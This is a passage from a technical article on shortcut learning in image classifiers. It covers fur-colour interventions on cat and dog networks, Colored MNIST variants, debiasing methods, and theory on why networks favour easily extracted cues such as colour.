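Both biased networks changed their prediction for a light-furred dog as its fur was darkened. The one trained on dark cats switched from dog to cat, and the one trained on dark dogs switched from cat to dog. The unbiased network predicted "dog" throughout, though its probability for "cat" rose.

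As a control, they darkened the background and left the dog alone. None of the networks changed its answer.

### A score for the change

To put a number on these curves, Penzel and Denzler define the *expected property gradient magnitude*. For a property X, such as fur colour, and a network F, it is

(1 / n) · Σ |change in F per step at version x|

where the sum runs over the n versions of the picture. They estimate the change at each version from its neighbours. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by one percentage point per step on average.

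The absolute value matters because effects can reverse. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a network that estimates age. Grey hair might raise its estimate for a young person, but platinum blond hair might not. The first and last pictures would then get nearly the same estimate, even though hair colour had a large effect in between.

They combine the score with a permutation test of whether the output follows the property or only fluctuates. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recompute the score each time and check how unusual the original score is. If eleven outputs rise evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours differ by 0.1, compared with 0.4 on average after shuffling. A smooth response therefore has an unusually low score compared with its shuffled versions, while a regular zigzag can have an unusually high one, so the test has to be two-sided. The significance level is 0.01.

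### The unbiased network's high score

The scores for the single dog are puzzling:

| Network | Fur score | Answer changed with fur? | Background score | Answer changed with background? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

All six responses are statistically significant. Fur clearly matters more than background for every network, but the unbiased network's fur score is only about a tenth lower than the biased networks' scores. For this picture, only changes in the networks' answers distinguish the networks that rely on fur colour from the one that mostly doesn't.

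The way the score is calculated suggests why. The average change per step, multiplied by the number of versions, is roughly the total change in the output, counting both rises and falls. With 92 versions, the biased networks' scores correspond to a total of about 1.0, which a single swing between certain "dog" and certain "cat" would produce. The unbiased network's score corresponds to about 0.9. Its probability for "cat" never crossed 0.5, so if the score covers all 92 versions, the output must have both risen and fallen, because it couldn't have changed by 0.9 in one direction.

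The score uses absolute values to pick up reversing effects, so it also counts movement that does not affect the final answer. The score depends on the step size too. With half as many steps, the same swing would give about twice the score, so scores can be meaningfully compared only for the same series of edits.

The permutation test does not help here because it checks for order in the outputs, not the size of the change. A network usually gives similar outputs for nearly identical pictures, so even a tiny drift, such as the background score of 0.00006, can be statistically significant.

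A network with no colour bias may also respond to these edits, because black fur hides shading that reveals the shape of the face and the editor may alter more than the colour. No network is perfectly unbiased either, and this one scored three points lower on light cats and dark dogs than on dark cats and light dogs.

The difference is clearer with more animals. Penzel and Denzler repeated the test on ten light dogs, which they darkened, and ten dark cats, which they lightened. The final version of their study, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), adds an average over all the dark cats in the test set.

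| Network | One light dog | Ten light dogs | Ten dark cats | All dark test cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | 0.0060 | 0.0064 | 0.0015 |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.0086 | 0.0121 | 0.0047 |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.0089 | 0.0108 | 0.0031 |

Across all the dark cats, the biased networks' scores are two to three times the unbiased network's. The original dog therefore seems to be an unlucky example, and a single picture is a poor basis for deciding whether a network is biased. The ten-image columns come from averaged curves and the last column from averaged scores, so scores are best compared within each column.

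### Comparison with heatmaps

The usual way to examine a single prediction is with a heatmap that marks the parts of the image that influenced it most. Penzel and Denzler tried six heatmap methods on the dog. One of them, LIME, hides patches of the image and estimates how much each patch contributes to the prediction.

Many of the maps highlighted the dog's head. The biased networks did respond to the head, but the maps don't show whether they responded to its colour or its shape. LIME's maps for the biased networks were hard to tell apart from its map for the unbiased network. The maps were much easier to interpret next to maps of the recoloured dog, in which the same regions counted towards the opposite answer.

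The researchers also applied an earlier method by Reimers and others, which tests whether a network's answers depend on a property among animals of the same species. The sweep involves the same conditional independence, but this method uses it to diagnose a network that has already been trained. One statistical test found that all three networks used both fur and background, and another found that none used either. The majority verdict was that all three used fur and only the biased ones also used background. Yet darkening the background had hardly changed the biased networks' answers for the single dog. A dependence across many photographs can come from something else that varies with the background, which editing the background directly is meant to rule out.

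### When the editor changes the wrong thing

That advantage holds only if the edit changes the intended property and nothing else. The editor mostly managed this for fur colour, but the guidance scale at which the fur turned dark varied between pictures. Averaging over animals therefore blurs the point at which a network changes its prediction. Penzel and Denzler picked the ten dogs and ten cats after checking the edits by eye, so these results exclude any failed edits.

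Background edits went wrong more often. In one example the background barely changed while the animal did, and in another the animal turned into a different one. Penzel and Denzler suspect that such instructions were rare in the editor's training data. For the ten-image test, they instead darkened or brightened the pixels near the edges of each photograph, assuming the animal was in the middle.

With this simpler edit, the unbiased network's background score on the ten light dogs was 0.0029, about half its fur score, and it labelled some of the dogs cats at the strongest settings. The researchers think the edit may have darkened the animals too. They conclude that, for now, a person has to inspect the edited pictures before treating a change in the network's answer as evidence about what caused the change.

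## Coloured digits

Penzel and Denzler had to inspect their edited photographs because the editor sometimes changed more than the fur. Handwritten digits avoid that problem because a short program can give any digit any colour without altering its shape, so researchers can make as many bias-conflicting images as they need. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images in shades of grey, each 28 by 28 pixels.

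Datasets of coloured digits are usually called "Colored MNIST", but the name covers several different tests. Kim and colleagues made one for the paper that introduced TB1 and TB2. Arjovsky and colleagues made one with two classes and deliberately wrong labels for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Nam and colleagues added exceptions to the ten-class design. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) did the same, and several later comparisons use its version.

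*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng et al., 2019) introduces Biased MNIST, which colours the background instead of the digit. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a variant of Colored MNIST. Multi-Color MNIST, from *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022), has two misleading colours in each image.

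| Version | Classes | How an image gets its colour | What has the colour | Conflict ratio in training | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 10 | random variation around the digit's own mean colour | digit | 0% by design | one of the ten mean colours at random |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 (0–4 and 5–9) | red or green, following the label with random flips | digit | 20% and 10% in two training groups | colour contradicts the label 90% of the time |
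| Rare exceptions (2021) | 10 | the digit's own colour, with some exceptions | digit | about 0.5, 1, 2 and 5% | colour unrelated to digit |
| Biased MNIST | 10 | the digit's own colour, with some exceptions | background | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1% | colour unrelated to digit |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 10 | one colour on the left, one on the right | two halves of the background | 1% for the left, 5% for the right | both colours unrelated to digit |

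### Ten colours with adjustable noise

Kim and colleagues assigned each digit a mean colour. For every training image, they drew a colour from a normal distribution around that mean and painted the digit with it. They varied the bias by setting the variance between 0.02 and 0.05. A smaller variance makes the dataset more biased, because the colour identifies the digit more reliably.

The colour cue is imperfect even at a nominal conflict ratio of 0%, where no digit is deliberately given another digit's colour, because similar colours overlap. The mean for 1 is teal, with red, green and blue values of 0, 128 and 128, and the mean for 3 is a blue with values of 0, 149 and 182. If the variance applies to each value on a scale from 0 to 1, these means are 0.23 apart, and the standard deviation is 0.14 at the lowest variance. About a fifth of the 1s would then have a colour closer to the mean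 for 3 than to the mean for 1, and at the highest variance about three tenths would.

Kim and colleagues tested what an ordinarily trained network had learned by painting every test digit in shades of a single colour, and repeated this for all ten colours. They displayed the answers as confusion matrices, tables with one row for each true digit and one column for each answer. The answers fall on the diagonal if the network classifies by shape, and in a single column if it uses only colour. For example, if all the zeros in training were reddish, a colour-only network labels every reddish digit a 0.

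The matrices for ordinary training had these vertical stripes. Teal and the similar blue produced some of the same stripes, so the network confused the two colours as well as the digits. Kim and colleagues' debiasing method removed the stripes.

This test gives more information than accuracy alone. A network could do badly on a teal 7 because it has never seen one, but its errors would then probably be spread over several digits. A stripe means that the network wrongly chooses the digit that the colour indicates. A dataset of only cats and dogs can't show this pattern, because each image has only one possible wrong answer.

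### When colour is the better predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues designed their version so that colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. They made each image in three steps:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Choose red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colours with a probability of 20% in the first training group, 10% in the second and 90% in the test set.

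Shape therefore gives the right label 75% of the time everywhere. Colour gives it 80% of the time in one training group and 90% in the other, or 85% overall if the groups are the same size, but only 10% of the time in the test set. For 10,000 images of each kind, the expected counts are:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape both give the label | 6,375 | 750 |
| Only colour gives the label | 2,125 | 250 |
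| Only shape gives the label | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Neither gives the label | 375 | 2,250 |
| **Correct answers from following colour** | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| **Correct answers from following shape** | 7,500 | 7,500 |

Adding shape to colour doesn't improve the predictions. When the two cues predict the same label, it doesn't matter which one is used. When they predict different labels, colour is right on 2,125 training images and shape on 1,125, so the rule with the fewest expected errors uses colour alone.

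A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training groups and 17.1% on the test set. The training score is above the 85% that the best rule would achieve on new images of the same kind, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels. The test score is close to the 10% that a colour-only classifier would get, but slightly higher because the network also made some use of shape.

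Arjovsky and colleagues use the difference between the two training groups to detect the misleading cue. Their method looks for features for which the same classifier is best in both groups. Colour fails this requirement because it is 80% reliable in one group and 90% in the other, while shape is 75% reliable in both. The method scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, however, its practical form can miss stable features even in simple problems.

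In the versions without label noise, colour never predicts the label better than shape does. With clean colours, the two cues tie at a conflict ratio of 0%, and shape is slightly better as soon as there are exceptions. A network trained until it fits every image would then at least have to deal with those exceptions. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, further fitting only makes the network memorise more wrong labels. A remedy that works in one setting may therefore fail in the other.

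*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) keeps the label noise and uses similar colour flips, but the task is to tell even digits from odd ones. One variant colours the digit and the other colours the background.

### A few hundred exceptions

Nam and colleagues gave between 0.5% and 5% of the training digits a colour belonging to one of the other nine digits. The 2021 dataset has the same nominal ratios. Lee and colleagues used it to test BiasEnsemble and listed the number of images. The last column of the table is an estimate.

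| Nominal conflict ratio | Conflicting images out of 55,000 | Actual ratio | Accuracy of ordinary training (%) | Estimated accuracy on conflicting images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 249 | 0.45% | 34.75 | 27.5 |
| 1% | 491 | 0.89% | 51.14 | 45.7 |
| 2% | 986 | 1.79% | 65.72 | 61.9 |
| 5% | 2,449 | 4.45% | 82.82 | 80.9 |

The actual ratios are about nine tenths of the nominal ones, probably because each exception got a random colour from all ten, which gave a tenth of them the usual colour for their digit.

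The same arithmetic affects the test scores. If colour is unrelated to digit in the test set, about a tenth of the images are bias-aligned by chance, so a colour-only classifier would score about 10%, compared with 0% on the cats and dogs test set of Lee and colleagues. The last column gives the score without the aligned images, assuming the network got all of them right.

These numbers are easier to interpret than the scores for cats and dogs because there are ten classes instead of two. Guessing could produce the 46% accuracy on dark dogs and bright cats, but it would give only 10% on conflicting digits. The network must have learned a good deal about shape from the 491 exceptions, which include five or six images for each of the 90 combinations of digit and wrong colour.

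When every training digit had the colour assigned to its class, the network learned almost nothing usable about shape. Seo and colleagues measured 99.96% accuracy on digits whose colour matched their class and 0.56% on digits whose colour conflicted with it. Even the checkpoint that did best on the conflicting test digits scored only 0.98%. Ordinary training came much closer to producing a colour-only classifier here than it did on cats and dogs in the same experiment.

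With 1% and 5% exceptions, Seo and colleagues measured scores of 37.84% and 76.79% on conflicting digits, choosing the checkpoint on validation images. These are somewhat lower than those from the earlier experiment, in which Lee and colleagues reported each run's best test score.

Ten classes also make the reversed colour rule much less useful, because rejecting the answer suggested by colour leaves nine possibilities instead of one. On conflicting digits, a random choice among those nine is right 11% of the time. The re-test results are consistent with this. With 1% exceptions and checkpoints selected using conflicting test images, Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble scored 75.29% on conflicting digits and 81.31% on aligned ones, whereas on cats and dogs it got most aligned images wrong. The digit network had clearly learned to read digits, though its accuracy on aligned images was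 about 18 points lower than with ordinary training.

### Coloured backgrounds

In Biased MNIST, the digits are white and the backgrounds are coloured. Bahng and colleagues assigned each digit one of ten background colours. They gave each training image its digit's colour with a probability between 99% and 99.9%, and otherwise one of the other nine. They tested on images whose background colour was unrelated to the digit. Their networks were convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the image, whereas Lee and colleagues used a simpler network without such filters.

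They also built a real colour-only classifier. Its filters cover one pixel at a time, so it can detect colour but not the shape of a stroke. It scored 100% on images with the usual backgrounds and 10% on the balanced test set at every conflict ratio.

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) repeated ordinary training with the same network design. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test set.

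| Conflict ratio | Ordinary training, 2019 | Ordinary training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| 0.5% | 72.1 | 75.1 |
| 0.3% | 33.4 | 66.1 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 10.0 |

The scores fall from nearly 90% to chance as the number of exceptions drops from about 600 to about 60 in 60,000 images. The two results at 0.3% differ by 33 points, so training details evidently matter a great deal in the steep part of this range. Bahng and colleagues reported that their debiasing method, which trains a network to differ from the colour-only one, raised accuracy at 0.3% from 33.4% to 64.2%. Ordinary training in 2026 scored slightly above 64.2% without any debiasing, so part of the original gain may reflect a weak baseline.

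Copied scores also need checking. For RUBi, another debiasing method, Bahng and colleagues reported 90.4% at a ratio of 0.5% and 43.0% at 0.3%, but the 2026 comparison swaps the two scores.

The conflict ratio alone doesn't determine how hard a test is. With about 1% exceptions, ordinary training scored 89.1% on coloured backgrounds and 51.14% on coloured digits. The type of network probably explains much of the difference, but the experiments also differ in the location of the colour and the number of exceptions.

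Only a tenth of the images in a balanced test set of ten digits are aligned, so a method can fail on all of them and still score 90%. With 0.3% exceptions, LearnedMixin scored 50.2% on the balanced set, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training, but only 6.7% on aligned images. This failure was visible because Bahng and colleagues reported both scores, along with a grid of accuracies for all 100 pairs of colour and digit.

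### Why the remedies are easier here

Anyone who knows that colour is the misleading cue can remove it from coloured digits by converting them to grayscale. If the conversion averages the three colour channels, pure red (255, 0, 0) and the teal used for 1 both become 85, the same grey. Other colours may still differ in brightness, but the digits keep their shape, and MNIST was grey to begin with. Converting cat and dog images to grayscale does not remove their misleading cue, which is the brightness of the fur.

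In the two-class test, a network trained on grayscale digits scored 73.0%, close to the 75% limit set by the label noise. Kim and colleagues found that their method usually did slightly better than grayscale conversion on their own digits. It beat ordinary training at every variance, but a developer who already knew about the colour would have gained little by using it instead of grayscale conversion.

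The shapes are also simple enough to learn quickly once colour no longer predicts the digit. Seo and colleagues used BiasEdit to add recoloured copies of the digits to a training set with no exceptions to the colour pattern. The average of accuracy on aligned and conflicting images rose from 50.26% to 94.40%, or about 44 points, compared with about 15 points from recolouring fur in the cats and dogs images. A good score on coloured digits shows that a method can stop a network from using colour when shape is easy to learn. Telling dogs from cats is harder, and the recoloured photographs are less exact.

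A method that works on one version of the coloured digits may not work on another. Lee and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' method on the dataset with rare exceptions, and it scored 36.29%, 49.48%, 63.30% and 81.30% at the four ratios, below ordinary training at three of them. As with cats and dogs, the reason may be that Lee and colleagues gave the method a single colour label per image, which would nearly always match the digit.

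### Two misleading colours at once

Real datasets can have more than one misleading cue, and a network that stops using one may turn to another. Multi-Color MNIST tests for this by splitting each digit's background into two coloured halves. In training, the left colour matches the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. Accuracy is measured separately for the four combinations of matching and misleading colours, then averaged.

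De Moura Matos and colleagues introduced a method called BISE in 2026. It starts with a network that has already gone through ordinary training and uses colour labels to learn an on-off switch for each neuron, leaving the weights unchanged. The aim is to find a smaller network inside the biased one that relies less on colour. The researchers also tried training the remaining neurons further, counting the exceptions more heavily.

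The table compares their results with some earlier ones they list. DebiAN, the method proposed along with the dataset, uses a second network to find groups of images on which the classifier performs differently, and gives more weight to the group on which it performs worse. FFW is an earlier method for finding such a smaller network, but it needs an unbiased dataset. All figures are percentages, and the last column is an estimate.

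| Method | Both colours match | Only left matches | Only right matches | Neither matches | Average of the four | Estimated share of all test images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 97.2 | 30.3 | 5.2 | 58.2 | 17 |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 | 52.0 | 14 |
| DebiAN | 100.0 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 72.0 | 29 |
| BISE | 100.0 | 88.8 | 44.5 | 7.7 | 60.3 | 19 |
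| BISE with further training | 100.0 | 97.5 | 71.1 | 13.7 | 70.6 | 27 |
| FFW | 34.57 | 35.17 | 39.86 | 35.85 | 36.37 | 36 |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mostly on the left colour, the more reliable of the two. Learning from Failure removed that reliance but left the network almost entirely dependent on the right colour. Its biased network had learned only the left colour, so the method gave more weight to images in which the left colour was misleading, and the right colour still indicated the correct class for most of those.

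The average of the four groups overstates how well such networks read digits. A classifier that used only the left colour would score 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, or 50% on average, although it can't read digits. In the test set, each colour matches the digit in 10% of the images. If the two colours are independent, neither matches in 81% of the images and both match in 1%. The last column weights the groups by these frequencies.

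De Moura Matos and colleagues point out that BISE has a higher average than FFW, even though FFW uses unbiased data. But FFW ranks higher when accuracy is counted over all test images, with about 36% right, while BISE gets about 19%, or 27% with further training. FFW is inaccurate on every group, but its accuracy hardly changes with the colours, while BISE still misclassifies more than 90% of the images in which both colours are misleading.

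## Colour against shape when both predict the label

Networks given ordinary training on the digits with two misleading colours favoured the colour that predicted the label more reliably. Networks trained on TB1, Kim and colleagues' set of bright dogs and dark cats, relied on fur colour, but reliability can't explain this because species predicts the label there just as well.

Kim and colleagues cite a study that seems to point the other way. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards shape over colour.

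### Networks that preferred shape

Ritter and colleagues borrowed their test from research on how children learn words. A child who hears a new name for an object tends to apply it to other objects of the same shape more often than to objects of the same colour, texture or size. To test networks for this tendency, the researchers used sets of three photographs, showing a probe object, an object of the same shape in a different colour, and an object of the same colour in a different shape. For example, the probe might be a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork and the colour match a silver guitar capo.

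They used an Inception network, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to compute features for the three pictures, and gave the probe the label of the match with the more similar features. The *shape bias* is the share of probes that got the label of the shape match, so 0.5 means no preference.

The shape bias was 0.68 (34 of 50) on sets photographed for psychology experiments, which consisted of ten sets of objects, each on five backgrounds. It was 0.97 (29 of 30) on sets that one of the researchers collected through an image search, all on white backgrounds.

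Most of this preference came from training. Across 15 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the average shape bias on the psychology photographs rose from 0.448 at the start of training to 0.628 at the end. The final shape bias varied between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.049, although their accuracy on ImageNet was nearly identical.

The two findings are compatible because the training sets differ in how well colour or brightness predicts the label. For many of ImageNet's thousand categories, colour is a weak guide and shape is usually better, since a car or a tuning fork can be almost any colour. In TB1, brightness predicts the label perfectly. Ritter and colleagues trace the shape bias partly to the statistics of ImageNet's labels and partly to the network's design, so there is no reason to expect the same preference from a network trained on other images.

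The choices also differ in difficulty. A tuning fork and a guitar capo have very different outlines, while cats and dogs are both furry, with four legs and a tail, and are photographed in many poses. Still, some of the shape preference learned on ImageNet probably carries over to the pets, which would help explain why pretrained networks did better on reversed animals.

### Equal cues, pulled apart afterwards

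To find out which cue a network relies on when the training data favour none, researchers have to make the cues equally predictive of the label and train from random weights. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, with 100 versions of each combination. They chose training images in which two of these properties always went together. If every triangle is red and every red shape is a triangle, a network can predict the label "triangle" equally well from colour or shape.

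They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on seven such classes. To test which properties the networks had retained, they froze the weights and trained a linear classifier to predict the colour, shape or texture from a layer's output, using new images in which these properties were independent. They call a property *decodable* if this classifier can predict it.

When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was less decodable than before training, even though it predicted every label. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more decodable. ResNet-50 showed the same order, with colour most decodable, then shape, then texture.

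Hermann and Lampinen's explanation is that the order already exists in an untrained network, and training then strengthens the features that are already easy to decode. In AlexNet with random weights, colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer, shape less well, and texture least well. This is plausible because a filter that adds up neighbouring pixels with random weights still passes on their colour, while an outline depends on how distant parts of the picture fit together.

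Scimeca and colleagues measured networks' answers rather than decodability, which shows what information a layer contains but not necessarily what determines the answer. They used DSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on a black background, and added colour as another property. In their training set, colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the three labels perfectly. They trained three very different networks ten times each: a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer (which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another).

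All three models relied mainly on colour. Over every combination of properties, their answers matched the colour close to 100% of the time. The answers of the feed-forward network and the transformer matched each of the other cues 33.3% of the time, the same as a model that follows only colour. The ResNet-20 also relied slightly on the other cues, favouring size over shape and shape over orientation. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, size became the main cue.

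On face photographs labelled by ethnicity, gender and age, the preferences were weaker but had a consistent order, with ethnicity first and age last. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using unlabelled cues.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each cue, which they estimate as the size of the smallest network that can learn it. They shrank a ResNet-20 until it could only just fit the labels with less than 1% training error:

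| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

In the theory they draw on, the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Simple functions can therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, and training is more likely to end at a simple function.

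They tested this by taking a network that had learned to go by shape, shifting its weights by a random amount and training it again on the ambiguous images. After larger shifts the network ended up relying on colour, whereas a network that started out relying on colour still did so even after a large shift. Shape was more stable than size by this measure, the reverse of their order in the table, so complexity explains why colour comes first better than it explains the order of the other cues.

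A single flat colour on a black background is a very simple visual cue, and models needed about a fifteenth as many parameters to classify the digits by colour as by shape. Fur brightness is a less clear cue because photographs contain shadows, pale carpets and dark sofas, so colour's advantage is probably smaller on pets. This fits Seo and colleagues' results for training sets in which colour always matched the label, where ordinary training came closer to a colour-only classifier on the digits than on the pets.

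### What the re-tests of 2025 and 2026 changed

Much of the later debate concerns texture. In 2019 Geirhos and others reported that networks trained on ImageNet mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, as in a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. This doesn't contradict Hermann and Lampinen, whose networks learned from drawings in which both cues predicted the label equally well.

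The score from the 2019 test is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It leaves out every other answer, so a network that names the shape in 20 of the 1,280 test pictures and the texture in 10 gets the same score as one that names the shape in 800 and the texture in 400. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also argues that the pictures do not fully separate the two cues.

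Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left, instead of putting cues in conflict. They converted images to grayscale to remove colour, smoothed them to reduce texture, and cut them into a grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

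| | Grayscale | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |

The standard network depended most on the shape of parts and least on colour. In tests on ordinary photographs, including a set of pet breeds, removing colour also reduced the performance of pretrained networks only slightly. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

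These results support the earlier interpretation of Ritter and colleagues' experiment, that the training data largely determine whether a network prefers colour or shape. They are weaker evidence about reliance on light and dark fur, because grayscale conversion preserves brightness. A network could lose almost no accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' colour test and still label every dark animal a cat.

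The re-tests also separate two questions that earlier work often merged. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a conflict test shows which cue dominates when cues disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. Training on TB1 and testing on dark dogs and bright cats is a conflict test, so the network may have learned a good deal about species that its answers don't reveal.

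Other work suggests that training can change this preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a conflict test in which standard image networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

### Predictivity and availability

On both accounts of colour's advantage, early decodability and low complexity, colour is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training set, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In TB1 colour and species have the same predictivity, so any preference between them has to come from availability. With 1% exceptions, colour is slightly less predictive than species, but networks trained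 in the ordinary way still rely on it.

A network can prefer the less predictive of two cues. Hermann and Lampinen had shown this with strings of ones and zeros. One half of each string contained an easy cue that a single layer could extract. The other half contained a hard cue that depended on whether two digits differed, which cannot be determined from either digit alone. The hard cue predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, but the network already preferred the easy cue when it was correct only 80% of the time.

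Hermann and colleagues directly controlled how reliable each cue was and how strongly it appeared in the input. They generated two hidden numbers per example, one for each cue, and turned them into a 100-number input in which either cue could be amplified. They compared trained networks with the best possible classifier, which also uses the less reliable cue to some extent. The networks relied on the amplified cue more than that classifier did, and the excess was larger in networks with more layers or with nonlinear layers, which practically all working networks have.

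Size has the same effect in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square in each image and used the colour of each shape as a cue. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. This matters for cats and dogs because fur can cover much of the photograph, while the facial features that distinguish the two animals take up a small part of it.

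Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for which of two cues a simple nonlinear network is more sensitive to. It is the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ measures its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the more predictive one. The rule gives which cue the network favours but not by how much, and it relies on several approximations, including that the examples of each class hardly vary.

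### The neural tangent kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption that examples hardly vary and study what happens when most of the training images share the misleading cue. One of their datasets is a version of the cats and dogs photographs in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs are dark. The test set is balanced.

They use the *neural tangent kernel*, a table that records, for each pair of images, how strongly a correction for one changes the network's output for the other. When training adjusts the weights slightly to improve the answer for a dark cat, the output for every other photograph also changes, probably more for another dark cat than for a bright dog. In an extremely wide network the table hardly changes during training, so the initial table predicts the whole course of learning.

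Such a table splits into separate patterns of output across the images, called eigenvectors, or eigenfunctions when they cover all possible images. The network learns each pattern at its own speed. The error remaining in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues early.

For their proofs Lim and colleagues use a linear network, which has no nonlinear steps between its layers. Its kernel is, up to a constant, the product of the two images' pixel values, added up over all pixels. They assume that the images form clusters, each with a share π of the data, an average image, and some random spread around it. In the simplest case the average images all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that each cluster has its own direction. The eigenvalue for a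 cluster's direction is then

λ = s + π

where s is the average spread, measured as a variance. Every image in a cluster pushes the weights in roughly the same direction, so a cluster with 95% of the images pushes 19 times as hard as one with 5%. With a spread of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15. By the time the error for the large cluster has fallen to 1% of its starting value, 52% of the error for the small cluster remains.

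This explains why networks learn the cue first, an order that debiasing methods such as Learning from Failure exploit. It doesn't explain why the cue still matters at the end of training, when the network has had time to learn the slower patterns too.

### Why the large cluster still dominates after training

Lim and colleagues calculate the final weight w that a linear network gives to each cluster's direction if it minimises the squared error. In the simple case above, the cost of a weight is

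π(1 − w)² + s·w²

The term π(1 − w)² is the error on the cluster's own average image, which disappears at a weight of 1. The term s·w² arises because the weight also amplifies the random variation among all the images. The best compromise is

w = π / (s + π)

For a small cluster, a large weight adds noise to every image and improves the answer for only a few. The table gives the result for clusters of 95% and 5%.

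| Spread s | Final weight, 95% cluster | Final weight, 5% cluster | Ratio of final weights | Ratio of learning speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 10.2 | 1.9 |

The last two columns always multiply to 19, the ratio of the cluster sizes. With tight clusters, the imbalance mainly affects how fast the network learns each cluster, and with enough training it treats both alike. With loose clusters, the network learns both at similar speeds, but the large cluster permanently keeps most of the influence. Pet photographs vary widely, so they are presumably closer to the loose case.

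This result is also consistent with Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no availability bias. They assumed almost no spread, and the top row shows that without spread the final weights are equal here too.

If the classes are the same size, the real dataset has two large clusters, bright dogs and dark cats, with 47.5% of the images each, and two small ones, dark dogs and bright cats, with 2.5% each. The ratio of large to small is still 19, but the clusters are not at right angles, because the average dark dog looks much like the average dark cat. Lim and colleagues note that when two clusters lie close together, the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue. Learning to tell a dark dog from a dark cat is therefore slow, and it also brings little benefit.

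At a conflict ratio of 0%, the small clusters don't exist, so cluster size can't explain a shortcut. The same linear model suggests that the network would rely on colour there because colour changes more of the picture than species does, even though both cues are equally reliable. If the two remaining clusters have opposite average images, the network's output is proportional to how well a photograph matches the difference between those averages, which has a colour part and a species part. If the colour part is twice as long, it contributes four times as much to the score. A bright dog then scores 4 + 1 = 5 and is classified as a dog, but a dark dog scores −4 + 1 = −3 and is classified as a cat.

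### Results on the cats and dogs

Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the set with 5% exceptions and recorded how often it labelled each kind of test animal "dog". The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Test animals | Labelled "dog" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs | 93.8 | 93.8 |
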